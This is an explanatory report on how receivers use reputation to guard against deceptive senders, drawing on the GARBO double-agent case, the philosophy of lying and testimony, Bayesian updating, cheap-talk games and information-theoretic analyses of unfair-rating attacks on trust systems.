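# Reputation as a defence against deceptive sources among communicating agents

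## Senders, receivers and reputations

In the study of communication, a sender's reputation is what other agents believe about its honesty or reliability. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, an animal, an organisation or a computer program. Agents that exchange messages can draw on many more observations than any one of them could make alone. But a receiver seldom sees the observation behind a message, and some senders benefit when the receiver gets things wrong. A receiver can protect itself by remembering how each sender has behaved and asking others what they remember. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and physicists have studied this problem, but they use the main terms in different senses. A wartime case helps to distinguish these senses.

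On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allied landings in Normandy, the double agent Juan Pujol sent German intelligence a long message saying that the landings were a diversion. He reported that the First US Army Group, a fictitious force under General Patton, had not yet moved from south-east England, and that the main assault would come in the Pas de Calais. The Germans believed that Pujol, a Spaniard, was their loyal spy in Britain, but he worked for the British Security Service, MI5, under the codename GARBO. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented all 27 sub-agents in his network.

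MI5's *Agent GARBO* explains how Pujol had earned the Germans' trust. In November 1942, for example, one of his letters described a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, bound for the Allied landings in North Africa. The report was true and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans replied that his last reports "were magnificent". By 1944 they had little means of checking what he told them. MI5 cites the official history of British wartime intelligence, which judged that the Germans, at least in Spain, had so much material from Pujol's network that they stopped trying to infiltrate Britain. The other agents who backed up his story also worked for MI5. Through July and August the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais. On 29 July they told Pujol that Hitler had awarded him the Iron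 Cross.

MI5 is describing its own success, but the National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, which describes the case files, confirms that the network was imaginary. It is harder to tell how much the message of 9 June influenced the German decision, because Hitler had thought all along that Calais was the most likely landing place.

Pujol was the sender, the agent that issues a message, and the German command was the receiver, the agent that decides what to believe because of it. His reputation was what the command believed about his honesty and reliability, and it was badly wrong. The command's trust was its willingness to rely on him in a given matter, in this case where to keep 21 divisions. A more doubtful command could have discounted the message, letting it change its beliefs less because the sender might be unreliable, or blocked him, ignoring all his messages.

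In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, the physicists Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) use a computer model of gossiping agents and measure an agent's honesty as the frequency, between 0 and 1, with which it reports what it believes. By that measure the letter about the convoy was an honest message, but it was still deceptive. Deception is sending a message in order to give the receiver a belief the sender takes to be false, and Pujol wanted the receiver to believe that he served Germany.

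On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whereas people can also deceive with true statements, by keeping silent, or by wearing a wedding ring when they are not married. In one example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. The entry also treats "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that someone is deceived only if they come to hold the false belief. This report uses the word more broadly to include failed attempts, because a receiver deciding how far to rely on a sender has good reason to count those too.

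### Being honest, being right and having a good name

Reliability is the probability that what a sender says is true. It depends on both honesty and knowledge, and a sender can have one without the other. For example, a sender who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when the enemy has none, is honest but mistaken.

The opposite case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead his interrogators about his comrade Gris. He believes Gris is staying with his cousins, so he tells the interrogators that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. The guards find Gris there and arrest him, so Ibbieta's statement was true even though he was lying.

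A little arithmetic puts both men in one formula. Take yes-or-no questions. Let h be the sender's honesty and k the probability that the sender's own belief is correct, and suppose that a lying sender states the opposite of what it believes, with lies no more common when it is mistaken. Its statement is true if it is honest and right, or if it lies and is wrong:

reliability = hk + (1 − h)(1 − k).

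If a sender is honest with probability h = 0.6 and has correct beliefs with probability k = 0.8, it speaks the truth 56 times in 100. In 8 of those, the sender tries to lie but is mistaken about the facts, as Ibbieta was. A perfectly honest sender whose beliefs are right three times in four has a reliability of 0.75, and so does a perfectly informed sender who lies one time in four. A receiver that only tallies true and false statements cannot tell these two apart. The difference matters because the liar can choose which quarter of the messages to falsify, as Pujol did with the one about Calais.

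Reputation consists of other agents' beliefs, which can be mistaken. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective*, describe a simulation run in which the most honest agent temporarily had the lowest reputation, after a habitual liar had spent the game promoting itself to the others. They compare the honest agent to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth who told the truth but was not believed. Reputation in their model covers only honesty, not competence or other qualities, so an honest but incompetent agent could have a very high reputation.

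Sources differ on whether a sender has one reputation or several. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a survey of methods for rating people and services online, uses the dictionary sense of someone's quality or character as people in general judge it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which is about AI agents that hand tasks to one another, likewise mean a public and verifiable history. But Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, denied that an objective reputation exists. In their scheme, a seller has a reputation only as seen by whoever supplied the feedback. Enßlin and colleagues go furthest and use the word for one receiver's opinion of one speaker, so a group of three agents has nine reputations, including each agent's opinion of itself. This plural sense fits private messages between agents better, because receivers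 may disagree about a sender and may have no public record to consult.

Trust draws on reputation but is not the same thing. Jøsang points out that "I trust you despite your bad reputation" is a normal remark, made by someone who knows the other person at first hand and gives that experience more weight than the reputation. Trust also depends on the stakes. In Jøsang's example, someone at a fire drill refuses to abseil from a third-floor window on a rope that looks rotten, but uses the same rope in a real fire, even though their estimate of its reliability has not changed. Jøsang calls that estimate reliability trust, and the willingness to depend on the rope decision trust. Willingness to rely on a sender is therefore decision trust. Tomašev and colleagues describe trust similarly, as a private threshold that depends on the context. An agent with an excellent public record can still fall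 short of the threshold for a dangerous task.

### Measuring belief and information

Acting on a message means changing a probability, and the rule for changing it is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and in the form that Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

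The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a receiver gives a claim a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 : 4. A sender who gets such questions right three times in four, whether the claim is true or false, then affirms it. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 : 4. Dividing each number by their sum converts the odds to probabilities of 0.43 for the claim and 0.57 against. The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through this step with the same odds. The claim is now about twice as probable to the receiver as before, but still more likely false than true. If the sender were right only half the time, the ratio would be 1 and the message would not change the odds.

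The figure of three in four usually comes from a record of the sender's past messages, which is often short. The Beta distribution, a probability curve over a rate between 0 and 1, represents this record with two counts. If a receiver starts with no opinion and then sees μ honest and λ dishonest messages from a sender, the height of the curve at honesty x is proportional to x^μ (1 − x)^λ, and its mean is (μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2). In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give a mean of 8/10, or 0.8.

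A record of 79 good and 19 bad has the same mean, but the receiver can be much surer of it because the standard deviation, a measure of the curve's spread, falls from 0.12 to 0.04. One more lie lowers the mean to 0.73 for the short record but only to 0.79 for the long one. Enßlin and colleagues use the same curve and allow fractional counts, because a receiver can rarely be certain whether it has just heard a lie.

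The remaining measures come from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A claim to which the receiver assigns a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, which is lower because the receiver already thinks the claim is probably false.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a sender sees a fair coin toss and reports it truthfully three times in four. After the report, the receiver gives the reported side a probability of 0.75. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the report has supplied 0.19 bits. The information leakage of a sender's reports is the mutual information between what it observed and what it reported. If the leakage is zero, the receiver learns nothing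 from the reports.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂ (p/q), compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same outcomes. It can measure surprise, or how far a message departs from what the receiver already believes. If the receiver gives a claim a probability of 0.2, a message that puts it at 0.8 carries 1.2 bits of surprise, and one that puts it at 0.3 carries 0.04. The simulated agents in *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* treat high surprise as a sign of lying, which keeps wild claims from overturning their beliefs. But surprise measures distance from the receiver's beliefs, which may be wrong. Pujol's false warning of a landing at Calais matched what the German command already expected, so a test of this sort would not have caught it.

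After a doubtful message, an agent's exact belief in the model is a mixture of "that was honest" and "that was a lie", which no single Beta curve can represent. The agent therefore stores the curve that loses the least information, measured by the same divergence, here between the exact belief and the stored one. Enßlin and colleagues argue that this unavoidable loss leaves agents open to rumour and self-deception.

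### The thesis and its open questions

*Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* argues that communication lets agents pool what they have seen but also invites deception, because an agent that accepts every message unfiltered will believe any claim that serves a malicious sender. Receivers therefore form beliefs about each sender's honesty, and use this reputation to decide how much to believe. Because a good reputation brings influence, it is valuable to every agent and becomes a target for manipulation, especially by agents that rely on deception. This argument does not depend on the details of any simulation.

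Each link could be weaker than it sounds. A receiver that weighs messages by reputation may form more accurate beliefs, or only beliefs that are harder to change. It may also be learning the reputations from liars. The claim that reputation is valuable needs evidence from outside the model, because Enßlin and colleagues assume it. They give every agent the goal of a high reputation, fix its strategy before the game starts, and do not study where the strategies come from. Advisers with something to gain, sellers with ratings to protect, and people who have tried to fake a good record provide better evidence.

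The authors' boldest conclusion is that reputation communication should exist wherever social interaction allows deception. They expect the resulting phenomena in non-human societies, biological or artificial, as well as in human ones. Their model cannot establish this. They call it a proof of concept and allow that some of its effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices. Experiments would have to show whether animals, people and language models rely less on a sender that has misled them.

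## Why an agent that believes every message can be manipulated

The case for filtering messages depends on three premises: messages are useful, a receiver usually cannot see how they were produced, and some senders gain from the receiver's mistakes. If all three hold, an agent that treats messages as facts lets those senders choose its beliefs.

Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that philosophers on both sides of the debate about believing what others say accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge. Pooling observations also makes estimates more accurate. Suppose a ferry runs late about half the time. An agent that estimates this rate from ten of its own crossings will typically be out by about 16 percentage points. If 100 agents pool ten crossings each, the typical error falls to 1.6 points. But this assumes that the pooled reports describe 1,000 separate crossings, which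 an agent receiving them usually cannot check.

### One observation, heard twice

Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time tells two people what it saw, and both pass it on to the same receiver, which starts at even odds. There is only one observation, so the receiver should multiply its odds once, by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and end with a probability of 0.80. If it treats the two reports as independent observations, it multiplies by 4 twice and ends at 16:1, or 0.94. A third report would raise the odds to 64:1, or 0.98.

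The log score is one way to measure such errors. It gives a receiver a loss of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the receiver assigned to the true outcome. A receiver that always says 0.5 loses 1 bit each time. Probabilities that match the true frequencies give the lowest average loss, and any other receiver's average loss is higher by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those frequencies and its beliefs. In this example, counting the observation twice adds 0.17 bits, and ignoring the source adds 0.28. Counting the observation three times adds 0.50, so a receiver that hears one fairly good source through three people without realising it would do better to hear nothing.

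People can mistake repeated information for independent evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave two groups of 47 people equivalent information for an estimation task. One group received separate signals, while the other received signals in which one figure was also factored into the rest. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping signals and 0.05 with separate ones. Participants earned an average of 10.25 euros with overlapping signals and 12.92 euros with separate ones. Higher stakes barely changed the scores. When Enke and Zimmermann simplified the task, the median score with overlapping signals fell to zero, which suggests that people mainly struggle to spot the overlap and correct for it.

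A sender can gain influence by repeating herself, without being right more often. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) models readers of a social-media feed who forget specific messages as others pile up. These readers count repeated information more than once, so a sender's influence depends on how often she posts. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) reaches a similar result for people who talk to their neighbours in a network. If they fail to allow for repetition, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is.

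A network of trusting agents can even turn one lie into near-certainty without anyone else lying. Suppose a liar tells Ana that a bank is about to fail. She thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, so she moves from even odds to 4 : 1, and she tells Ben and Carla how sure she is. They have no view of their own and trust her, so they move to 4 : 1 as well. Both then tell Dev, who treats their reports as independent and reaches 16 : 1. When Dev tells Ana, she multiplies her own 4 : 1 by his 16 : 1 and arrives at 64 : 1, a probability of 0.98. Her confidence rises because her own message has come back to her through someone she had not told.

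### Beliefs that have lost their source

If someone now exposes the liar, Ana can correct her belief only if she recorded how much each report changed it. Suppose a receiver starts at even odds, multiplies them by 4 because of a report from Pavel and by 1.5 because of a report from Rosa, and reaches 6 : 1. When Pavel is exposed as a fraud, the receiver can divide by 4 and return to 1.5 : 1, a probability of 0.60. If it stored only the 6 : 1, it doesn't know what to divide by, because it can't tell how much each report contributed.

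Each simulated agent in *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* stores a separate Beta distribution for each acquaintance's honesty and keeps no record of how its beliefs about one depended on its beliefs about another. So it cannot undo the effect of a message it has accepted, even after concluding that the sender was deceiving it. Enßlin and colleagues built the agents this way to imitate minds with limited capacity.

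Storing a factor for each sender would not always be enough. While the receiver believed Pavel, it may have lowered its trust in people who contradicted him. It may also have passed his claim on to others, who remember hearing it from the receiver. To undo the lie, the receiver would have to correct these effects too. If the German command had discovered in June 1944 that Pujol worked for MI5, it would have had to discard the reports of his 27 invented sub-agents as well, along with whatever it had concluded from them. A receiver that gave such reports less weight at the start would have less to correct.

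### Who gains from a receiver's mistakes

The argument also assumes that some senders profit from error, and examples are easy to find. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, cite evidence that financial analysts make over-optimistic recommendations that deceive some investors. They also give the examples of advertisers and of academics who write inflated letters of recommendation for their students.

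A sender gains nothing from a lie that nobody acts on. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' summary of the reputation simulations, therefore overstates the case when it says that deception always has advantages. How much a sender gains depends on how receivers interpret the lie. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* argues that if receivers had no means of detecting lies, notorious and extreme lying would automatically be the most successful strategy.

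A receiver that believes every message can do worse than one that ignores them all, even when the sender is right more often than not. Suppose a sender's claims are true 60% of the time. A credulous receiver gives each claim a probability of 0.99, while a deaf receiver ignores the sender and stays at 0.5. Compared with a receiver that gives each claim a probability of 0.6, the credulous receiver's average log loss is 1.70 bits per claim higher, and the deaf receiver's is 0.03 bits higher. Most of the difference comes from the 40% of claims that are false. The credulous receiver gives the truth a probability of only 0.01 in those cases, so its log loss on each is 6.6 bits. The sender would have to be right more than 85% of the time for believing its claims at 0.99 to work better than ignoring them.

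The log score punishes overconfidence harshly, so an example with ordinary payoffs is a useful check on the result. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) describes an agent that gives a claim even odds of being true. The agent can stay out, which gains nothing, or act, which gains 20 if the claim is true and loses 30 if it is false. Acting makes sense only if the probability that the claim is true is above 0.6. A favourable signal should raise the agent's probability to 0.56, which is too low to act on. If the agent overreacts and raises it to 0.63, it acts and loses 1.9 on average. Without the signal, it would have stayed out and lost nothing.

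An adversary can make such losses as large as it likes. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, consider an adversary who knows how an agent updates its beliefs and chooses which bets to offer after the agent has seen its evidence. If the agent's beliefs move further than Bayes' rule allows, the adversary offers a bet that only an overconfident agent would take, and raises the stakes. If the agent's beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough, no set of bets can make it lose on average.

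This is a good argument for caution, but whether a receiver changes its beliefs too far depends on how much information the message carries. If a sender's messages carry none, Bayes' rule requires the receiver to leave its beliefs unchanged, and even a small change is an overreaction. A receiver that halves the weight of every message can therefore still be misled by a sender whose messages deserve no weight.

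### When listening cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. This well-known theorem seems to contradict the claim that an agent can be manipulated if it believes every message. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces versions of it to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

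Suppose an agent can choose among several acts, and can first make an observation with several possible outcomes. Let f(j, k) be the utility it expects from act j if the outcome is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each outcome, and the right side is the value of choosing one act for all outcomes. Looking first is never worth less, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking, and it switches to another only when it expects to gain.

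An agent that receives a message observes that a particular sender made a particular claim, but it need not become certain that the claim is true. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, if one source is a noisy version of another, every Bayesian finds the cleaner source at least as good, whatever decision it faces. Pure noise is a noisy version of any source, so any source is at least as good as none. That includes a habitual liar, provided the receiver knows how the lies depend on the facts, though such a sender can still hide information.

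These theorems have limits. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's result does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Evidence is also not always free. Listening to Pujol hurt the Germans if, as the official history judged, it led them to stop trying to place other agents in Britain.

But the main limit of Good's theorem is that the agent calculates its expected gain from its own probabilities, including its opinion of the sender. The credulous receiver in the earlier example thinks the sender is right 99% of the time. It expects to lose 0.08 bits per claim if it listens and 1 bit if it doesn't, so it listens. The sender is in fact right 60% of the time, and the receiver loses 2.67 bits per claim. Good's theorem still holds for this receiver, because listening was reasonable given what it believed about the sender, but that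 belief was wrong.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that Blackwell's theorem does not guarantee that better data will help an agent whose decision rule is not the best response to the evidence, because the data can move the agent towards beliefs at which its rule errs. Even a cautious agent can do worse with better data. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, with the same payoffs of 20 and −30, an agent always moves its beliefs only half as far as it should. It earns 5 on average from a coarse signal but 4.6 from a more detailed one, because it fails to act on one of the extra readings.

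A better model of the sender allows that a message may not be what it seems. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. If she would send such an email with probability 1 in 100 when she needs money and 1 in 10,000 when she doesn't, then taken at face value, the email multiplies the odds that she needs money by 100. But if there is a 5% chance that a scammer controls her account, and the scammer would send the email with probability 1 in 50 whether or not she needed money, the email multiplies the odds by only about 10.

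If the acquaintance were ten times less likely to ask for money in either case, the face-value factor would still be 100. But for an agent that allows for the scammer, the factor would drop to about 2, because the alternative explanation becomes more likely as genuine messages become rarer. Noor and Yang prove that an agent who reasons like this is still a Bayesian who is unsure what produced the message.

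### Receivers who know what the sender wants

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a receiver whose model of the sender is exactly right. The sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The two want somewhat different actions, and both know it. Sending a message does not itself affect either side's payoff, so economists call the exchange cheap talk. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

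Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, and the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver guesses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A sender with a lower number prefers the lower guess, and one with a higher number prefers the higher guess, so neither has a reason to lie. The conflict of interest makes the messages vague, but they don't mislead the receiver, whose guesses are right on average.

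A credulous receiver would instead believe any number the sender named. The sender would add 0.1 to the truth and, except near the top of the scale, get exactly the guess it wanted. Yet the credulous receiver's guesses would be closer to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the receiver in equilibrium and 0.083 for one that ignores the sender and always guesses 0.5.

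The wary receiver does better than the credulous one when interests diverge further. If the sender wants the guess to be 0.4 too high, no message is informative in equilibrium, so the wary receiver guesses 0.5. Its error is 0.083, compared with 0.117 for the credulous receiver. The sender chooses the credulous receiver's belief in both cases, but does serious damage only when its goal is very different from the receiver's. The argument that credulity makes a receiver vulnerable is therefore strongest when the receiver does not know which kind of sender it is facing.

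A receiver that understands the sender does not always need to know where a message came from. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that a receiver sometimes does better when it is unsure whether the sender knows anything.

Real audiences probably include both wary and credulous people. Kartik and colleagues analyse this case for numbers with no upper limit, such as a stock price. The sender exaggerates, the wary receivers work back to the truth, and the credulous ones believe the exaggeration. If the sender cares about the average response of a market, it exaggerates until that average is what it wants. Suppose it wants the average estimate to be 0.1 too high and a quarter of investors are credulous. Since the other three-quarters are not fooled, the credulous quarter must end up 0.4 too high. The fewer credulous investors there are, the further each of them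 is misled.

If every investor saw through the bias, a bank would gain from separating its research from its investment banking, because its advice would become more believable. When some investors are credulous, the bank may prefer to keep the bias, which Kartik and colleagues see as a possible reason to make the separation compulsory.

### Whether to trust by default

A receiver that meets a stranger has little to base a model on, and philosophers have long disagreed about what it may believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two main camps. Reductionists, who follow David Hume and include Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid and include Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may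 believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it.

Reductionists object that default trust would permit gullibility. In one of their cases, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to describe hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but no reason to believe it either. An anonymous blog post raises the same problem.

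Non-reductionists reply that the demand for reasons is too strict. To check that people generally tell the truth, a hearer might ask Bill to confirm what Alice said, then ask Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, and so on without end. A three-year-old cannot check its parents' record. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

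Both sides have moderated their views. Many reductionists now ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, rather than a check on testimony in general. Fricker exempts young children from this requirement. Some philosophers combine the two views and hold that weak reasons are enough if the speaker is in fact reliable. Non-reductionists accept that the right to believe lapses as soon as the hearer has good reason for doubt, and some also require the hearer to watch for such reasons. Reid himself thought that people have a natural sense of when not to trust a speaker.

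So neither camp defends an agent that believes every message. Their remaining disagreement is roughly about how reliable a receiver should assume an unknown sender to be. Default trust works well where most senders are honest and the dishonest ones give themselves away, though psychologists disagree about how well people notice. It works badly against a skilled liar, who takes care to give the receiver no reason for doubt.

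But a skilled liar can supply positive reasons too. By June 1944 events had confirmed some of Pujol's reports, so the German command could have believed him about Calais by Hume's standard. It also saw no reason to doubt him, which would have been enough by Reid's.

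## How much a message tells when its sender may be lying

*Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) measures, in bits, how much a receiver learns from a message that may be a lie. In its model, a buyer asks an adviser how dependable a seller is. The adviser has dealt with the seller n times and seen between 0 and n successful deals, so there are n + 1 possible outcomes. It reports a number from the same range. The buyer knows n and initially considers every outcome equally likely.

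With probability p, the adviser is honest and reports what it saw. Otherwise it is strategic and can choose its report by any rule. A strategic adviser may tell the truth when that suits its purpose, so p can be lower than the share of the adviser's reports that are true.

### Why a consistent liar does little harm

Suppose the adviser has seen five deals and is honest with probability 0.4. If it is strategic, it subtracts the number of successes from five and reports the result, so four becomes one and five becomes none. A buyer who knows this and hears "four" assigns a probability of 0.4 to four successes and 0.6 to one, and can rule out the other four outcomes. The buyer's uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 0.97, so the report supplies 1.61 bits, even though the adviser is more likely to be lying than not.

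A strategic adviser who picks one of the five false numbers at random does far more damage. A buyer who hears "four" then gives it a probability of 0.4 and each other outcome 0.12, so the report supplies only 0.22 bits. Wang and colleagues therefore define the worst attack as the one whose reports give the buyer the least information, a quantity they call information leakage. Some rating systems already make use of consistent liars. BLADE, for example, learns how an adviser's ratings relate to the buyer's own experience and can reverse the ratings of an adviser who always gives good sellers bad ratings.

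A strategic adviser sometimes has to tell the truth to avoid giving information away. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game played with one ace, one king and one queen, in which the highest card wins. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies, Alice can work out from the answer "the queen" that he has the ace.

### When reports become worthless

The strategic adviser can reduce the leakage to zero only if p is at most 1/(n + 1). For the buyer to learn nothing from a report, the probability of that report must be the same whatever the adviser saw. An adviser that saw j successes reports j with probability at least p, because it is honest with probability p. It must therefore also report j with probability at least p after every other outcome. The probabilities of the n + 1 possible reports add up to 1, so (n + 1)p cannot be more than 1.

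If p is below the threshold, the strategic adviser can hide everything by sometimes telling the truth. With two deals and p = 0.2, it tells the truth one time in six and gives each of the two false numbers five times in twelve. Together with the honest reports, this makes each number come up a third of the time, whatever happened. If the strategic adviser never told the truth, the reported number would probably be wrong, and the buyer could learn something from that.

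Above the threshold, the strategic adviser does best by never telling the truth and choosing evenly among the false reports. The leakage is then

log₂(n + 1) + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/n).

The first term is the buyer's uncertainty before the report, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains after it. Spreading the lies evenly leaves the buyer as unsure as possible about which other outcome might be real. Adding true reports would only help the buyer, because the reported outcome is already the most probable.

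| Deals seen (n) | Chance of honesty (p) | Threshold for zero leakage | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Least possible leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 2.58 | 0.22 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.70 |

Yes-or-no reports are useful only if most advisers are honest. With more possible outcomes, reports can be useful even if most advisers are dishonest, because honest reports all give the true outcome, while lies are spread over several false ones. In the table's last three rows, the adviser is probably dishonest but the buyer still learns something, though very little with only two deals.

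The buyer cares about the seller's long-run success rate, not the adviser's own tally. Wang and colleagues prove that a report that reveals nothing about one reveals nothing about the other. But above the threshold, the strategy that best hides the tally is not always the one that best hides the success rate, and large lies can hide the rate better. With two deals and p = 2/3, their computer search found a strategy that hides the rate better than an even scattering does, in which a strategic adviser who saw two failures claims two successes 71% of the time.

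### Advisers who collude

These results assume that advisers act independently. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*, let k of m advisers coordinate their reports. Each adviser has its own yes-or-no opinion, equally likely to be either, and the receiver knows how many advisers are colluding but not which ones. The colluders can change at most k answers, so the true set of opinions differs from the reported set in at most k places. They do best by making all these possibilities equally likely, which leaves a leakage of

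m − log₂[C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)],

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i advisers from m. The theorem as printed has a different expression, but its proof and the paper's worked figures lead to this one. With four advisers, two of them colluding, there are 11 possibilities, so the reports supply at least 0.54 of the 4 bits. In the strategy that achieves this minimum, each colluder tells the truth three times in 11.

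Attackers gain very little by colluding. If 10 of 30 advisers are attackers, the reports supply at least 4.38 bits of information when the attackers act independently and at least 4.34 when they collude.

This result is limited to a model in which every adviser has seen something different. If they all report on the same fact, coordination among the liars can matter much more. Suppose 100 advisers have seen the same one of six outcomes, and the receiver knows that exactly 40 are honest. If the 60 liars scatter their reports across the five false outcomes, each gets about 12, and the true one stands out with 40. But if 40 of the liars agree on one false outcome and the other 20 choose different ones, the receiver sees two outcomes with 40 reports each and cannot tell which is true.

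Wang and colleagues also used their measure to check how demanding other researchers' tests of rating systems were. In one test, attackers gave only positive ratings. If 20 of 100 advisers do this, the reports supply 61 bits of information, but the same 20 could reduce that to 31 by reporting differently. Another test included advisers who always reported the opposite of what they saw. With 20 such liars among 30 advisers, the paper's formula gives 5.2 bits (the paper prints 22.52 because it used base-10 logarithms), but the lowest possible figure is 0.03. A system can therefore pass such tests and still fail against attackers who choose their reports more carefully.

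### Advisers who change over time

An adviser who answers many questions can vary its behaviour, and the receiver may be able to check its earlier answers. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) studies a series of n yes-or-no reports. If the receiver can never check past reports, a strategic adviser can keep it wholly ignorant whenever p is at most 1/2, however long the series is. If the receiver can check each report before the next one arrives, the adviser can do this only when p is at most 1/2ⁿ. For five reports, that is 1/32, or about 3%.

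The same counting argument explains the lower threshold. A series of n yes-or-no observations has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and a receiver that checks as it goes ends up with as much information as one that considers the whole series at once. An honest adviser reports the whole series correctly, so a strategic one has to hide the correct series among 2ⁿ possibilities.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for two reports, the threshold stays at 1/4 as long as the checks are better than guesswork. Their numerical results for five reports show the same pattern. But a receiver whose checks are barely better than guesswork will learn very little above the threshold.

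Camouflage, in which an adviser reports honestly for a while and then starts lying, is a weak attack by this measure, although designers of rating systems have worried about it most. With five reports and p = 0.4, it leaks 4.03 of the 5 bits to a receiver that can check, exactly as much as lying from the start. The receiver knows when a dishonest adviser would switch, so it is uncertain only about whether this adviser is honest, which is less than one bit of uncertainty.

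The most harmful adviser chooses at random among the 31 patterns of true and false reports that contain at least one lie, and it leaks only 1.06 bits. Its first report is true with probability 15/31. Once it has lied, it decides whether each later report is true by a fair coin toss.

The result does not settle whether a sender can gain by earning trust on small matters and exploiting it on a large one. The measure gives every report the same weight, but Pujol's late warning about the convoy did the Allies no harm, while his message about Calais concerned the main battle in the west. The receiver in the model also knows a dishonest adviser's strategy, including when it would switch, whereas the German command did not suspect that there would be a switch.

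### Blocking and discounting

If a probable liar's reports contain information, a receiver that blocks the liar loses it. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks*, conclude that blocking suspicious advisers never makes a rating system more robust and can make it less robust. They define robustness as the information that remains under the worst attack.

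They first prove that a receiver's average log loss is at least its initial uncertainty minus the leakage, however it combines its reports, because processing cannot add information the reports lack. In the example with five deals and p = 0.4, the loss is at least 2.58 − 0.22 = 2.36 bits under the worst attack.

The result about blocking resembles Good's theorem about free evidence, in that an extra report can never reduce mutual information. Blocking a report discards any information that discounting would have kept. If the adviser's honesty is below the threshold and the adviser attacks in the worst way, blocking loses nothing, but if the adviser attacks in any other way, blocking may lose information.

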